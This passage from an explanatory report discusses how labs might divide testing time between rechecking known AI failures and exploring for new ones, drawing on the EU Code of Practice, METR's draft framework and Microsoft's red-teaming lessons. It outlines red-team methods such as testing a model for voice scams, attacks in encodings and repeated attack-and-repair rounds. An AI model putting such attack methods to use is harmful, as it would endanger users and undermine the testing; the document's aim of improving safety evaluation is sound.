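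Rare but catastrophic harms are the hardest to budget for. Suppose a failure occurs once in 100,000 sessions and is 10,000 times as harmful as an average new failure. A hundred sessions have only a 0.1% chance of revealing it, but on the scale used in the table, that chance is worth 10, more than the other discoveries in any row. If the failure instead occurs once in 10 million sessions, the same effort is worth 0.1. Nobody can measure such rates in advance, so the best division of the budget depends almost entirely on a guess about them.

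For these harms, a lab could set aside a minimum amount of testing time and apply the equal-benefit rule to the rest. The team should use the reserved time to look for situations that make the failure more likely, as Anthropic did with the hacking scenario it built after the summer's incidents, rather than to run more sessions of the usual kind.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) gives some evidence for this approach. Ordinary sampling needs too many trials to measure 99.999% reliability, but the researchers found that a small share of inputs caused most failures, and they used this pattern to estimate very low failure rates with fewer trials. Some models with indistinguishable benchmark scores had substantially different failure rates. However, the method requires tasks whose inputs testers can vary systematically, and it is unclear whether catastrophic behaviour by agents clusters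 in the same way.

### Published rules and positions

None of the following documents sets a ratio between the two kinds of testing. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest to requiring both. It covers large-scale risks from the most advanced models, such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. Under Measure 3.2, developers who sign the code commit to including open-ended testing in their evaluations to find "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". Rerunning a fixed suite would not meet this commitment unless the developer also did some exploration, though a small amount might be enough.

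Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission can enforce against them from August 2, 2026.

Under Measure 1.2, signatories also run lighter evaluations, which may be automated, at chosen points in a model's life. They must complete a full assessment before release but don't have to repeat parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate. This exemption fits the equal-benefit rule, because rechecking an unchanged model achieves little unless attackers have improved.

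The code also reduces some duties for a model that is about as safe as one already assessed. The new model must score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm and know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. If the benchmarks are saturated, the decision depends on what the developer can foresee. A developer that has explored little is less likely to foresee a new kind of harm, so its lack of exploration could help it qualify for lighter duties.

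METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might turn the code into a schedule. Its imaginary developer runs light checks each time effective computing power doubles, after each later phase of training, and before giving a model new tools. It runs a full assessment before release, after any material change and, for its most capable models, generally at least every six months. METR doesn't present the draft as an ideal policy. Tying checks to the size of a change makes sense because larger changes are more likely to bring back old failures. But the failures at Anthropic and OpenAI show that a small change to a prompt or reward can also do damage.

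Microsoft's AI red team argues in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) that red teaming is different from safety benchmarking. Benchmarks measure kinds of harm that are already defined and make it easy to compare models. Red teaming takes much more human effort but can reveal new kinds of harm, which researchers can then turn into benchmarks. In one operation, the team connected a language model to speech software to test whether it could run a scam by voice, which a set of written prompts would not have shown.

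At Microsoft, partner teams run the safety benchmarks, which lets specialists concentrate on looking for new failures. But moving time from one kind of testing to the other also means moving it between teams, so someone with authority over both budgets would have to compare what each kind of testing is finding.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also advise testers to consider what a model can do before choosing attacks. For example, a small model that can't read text in a particular encoding is not worth testing with instructions in that encoding. Skipping such attacks saves time on both discovery and rechecking, but only until a later model can read the encoding and the lab has to test them.

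For deliberate attacks, they suggest using repeated rounds of attack and repair to make a successful attack take more effort and money than it is worth to the attacker. A lab could then judge an hour of testing by how much more effort and money an attack takes afterward, which may be easier to measure than expected harm. This measure doesn't work for accidents, such as a person in distress receiving a dangerous reply to an ordinary question, because nobody is trying to cause them. For those, the lab still has to estimate how often such replies occur and how much harm they do.
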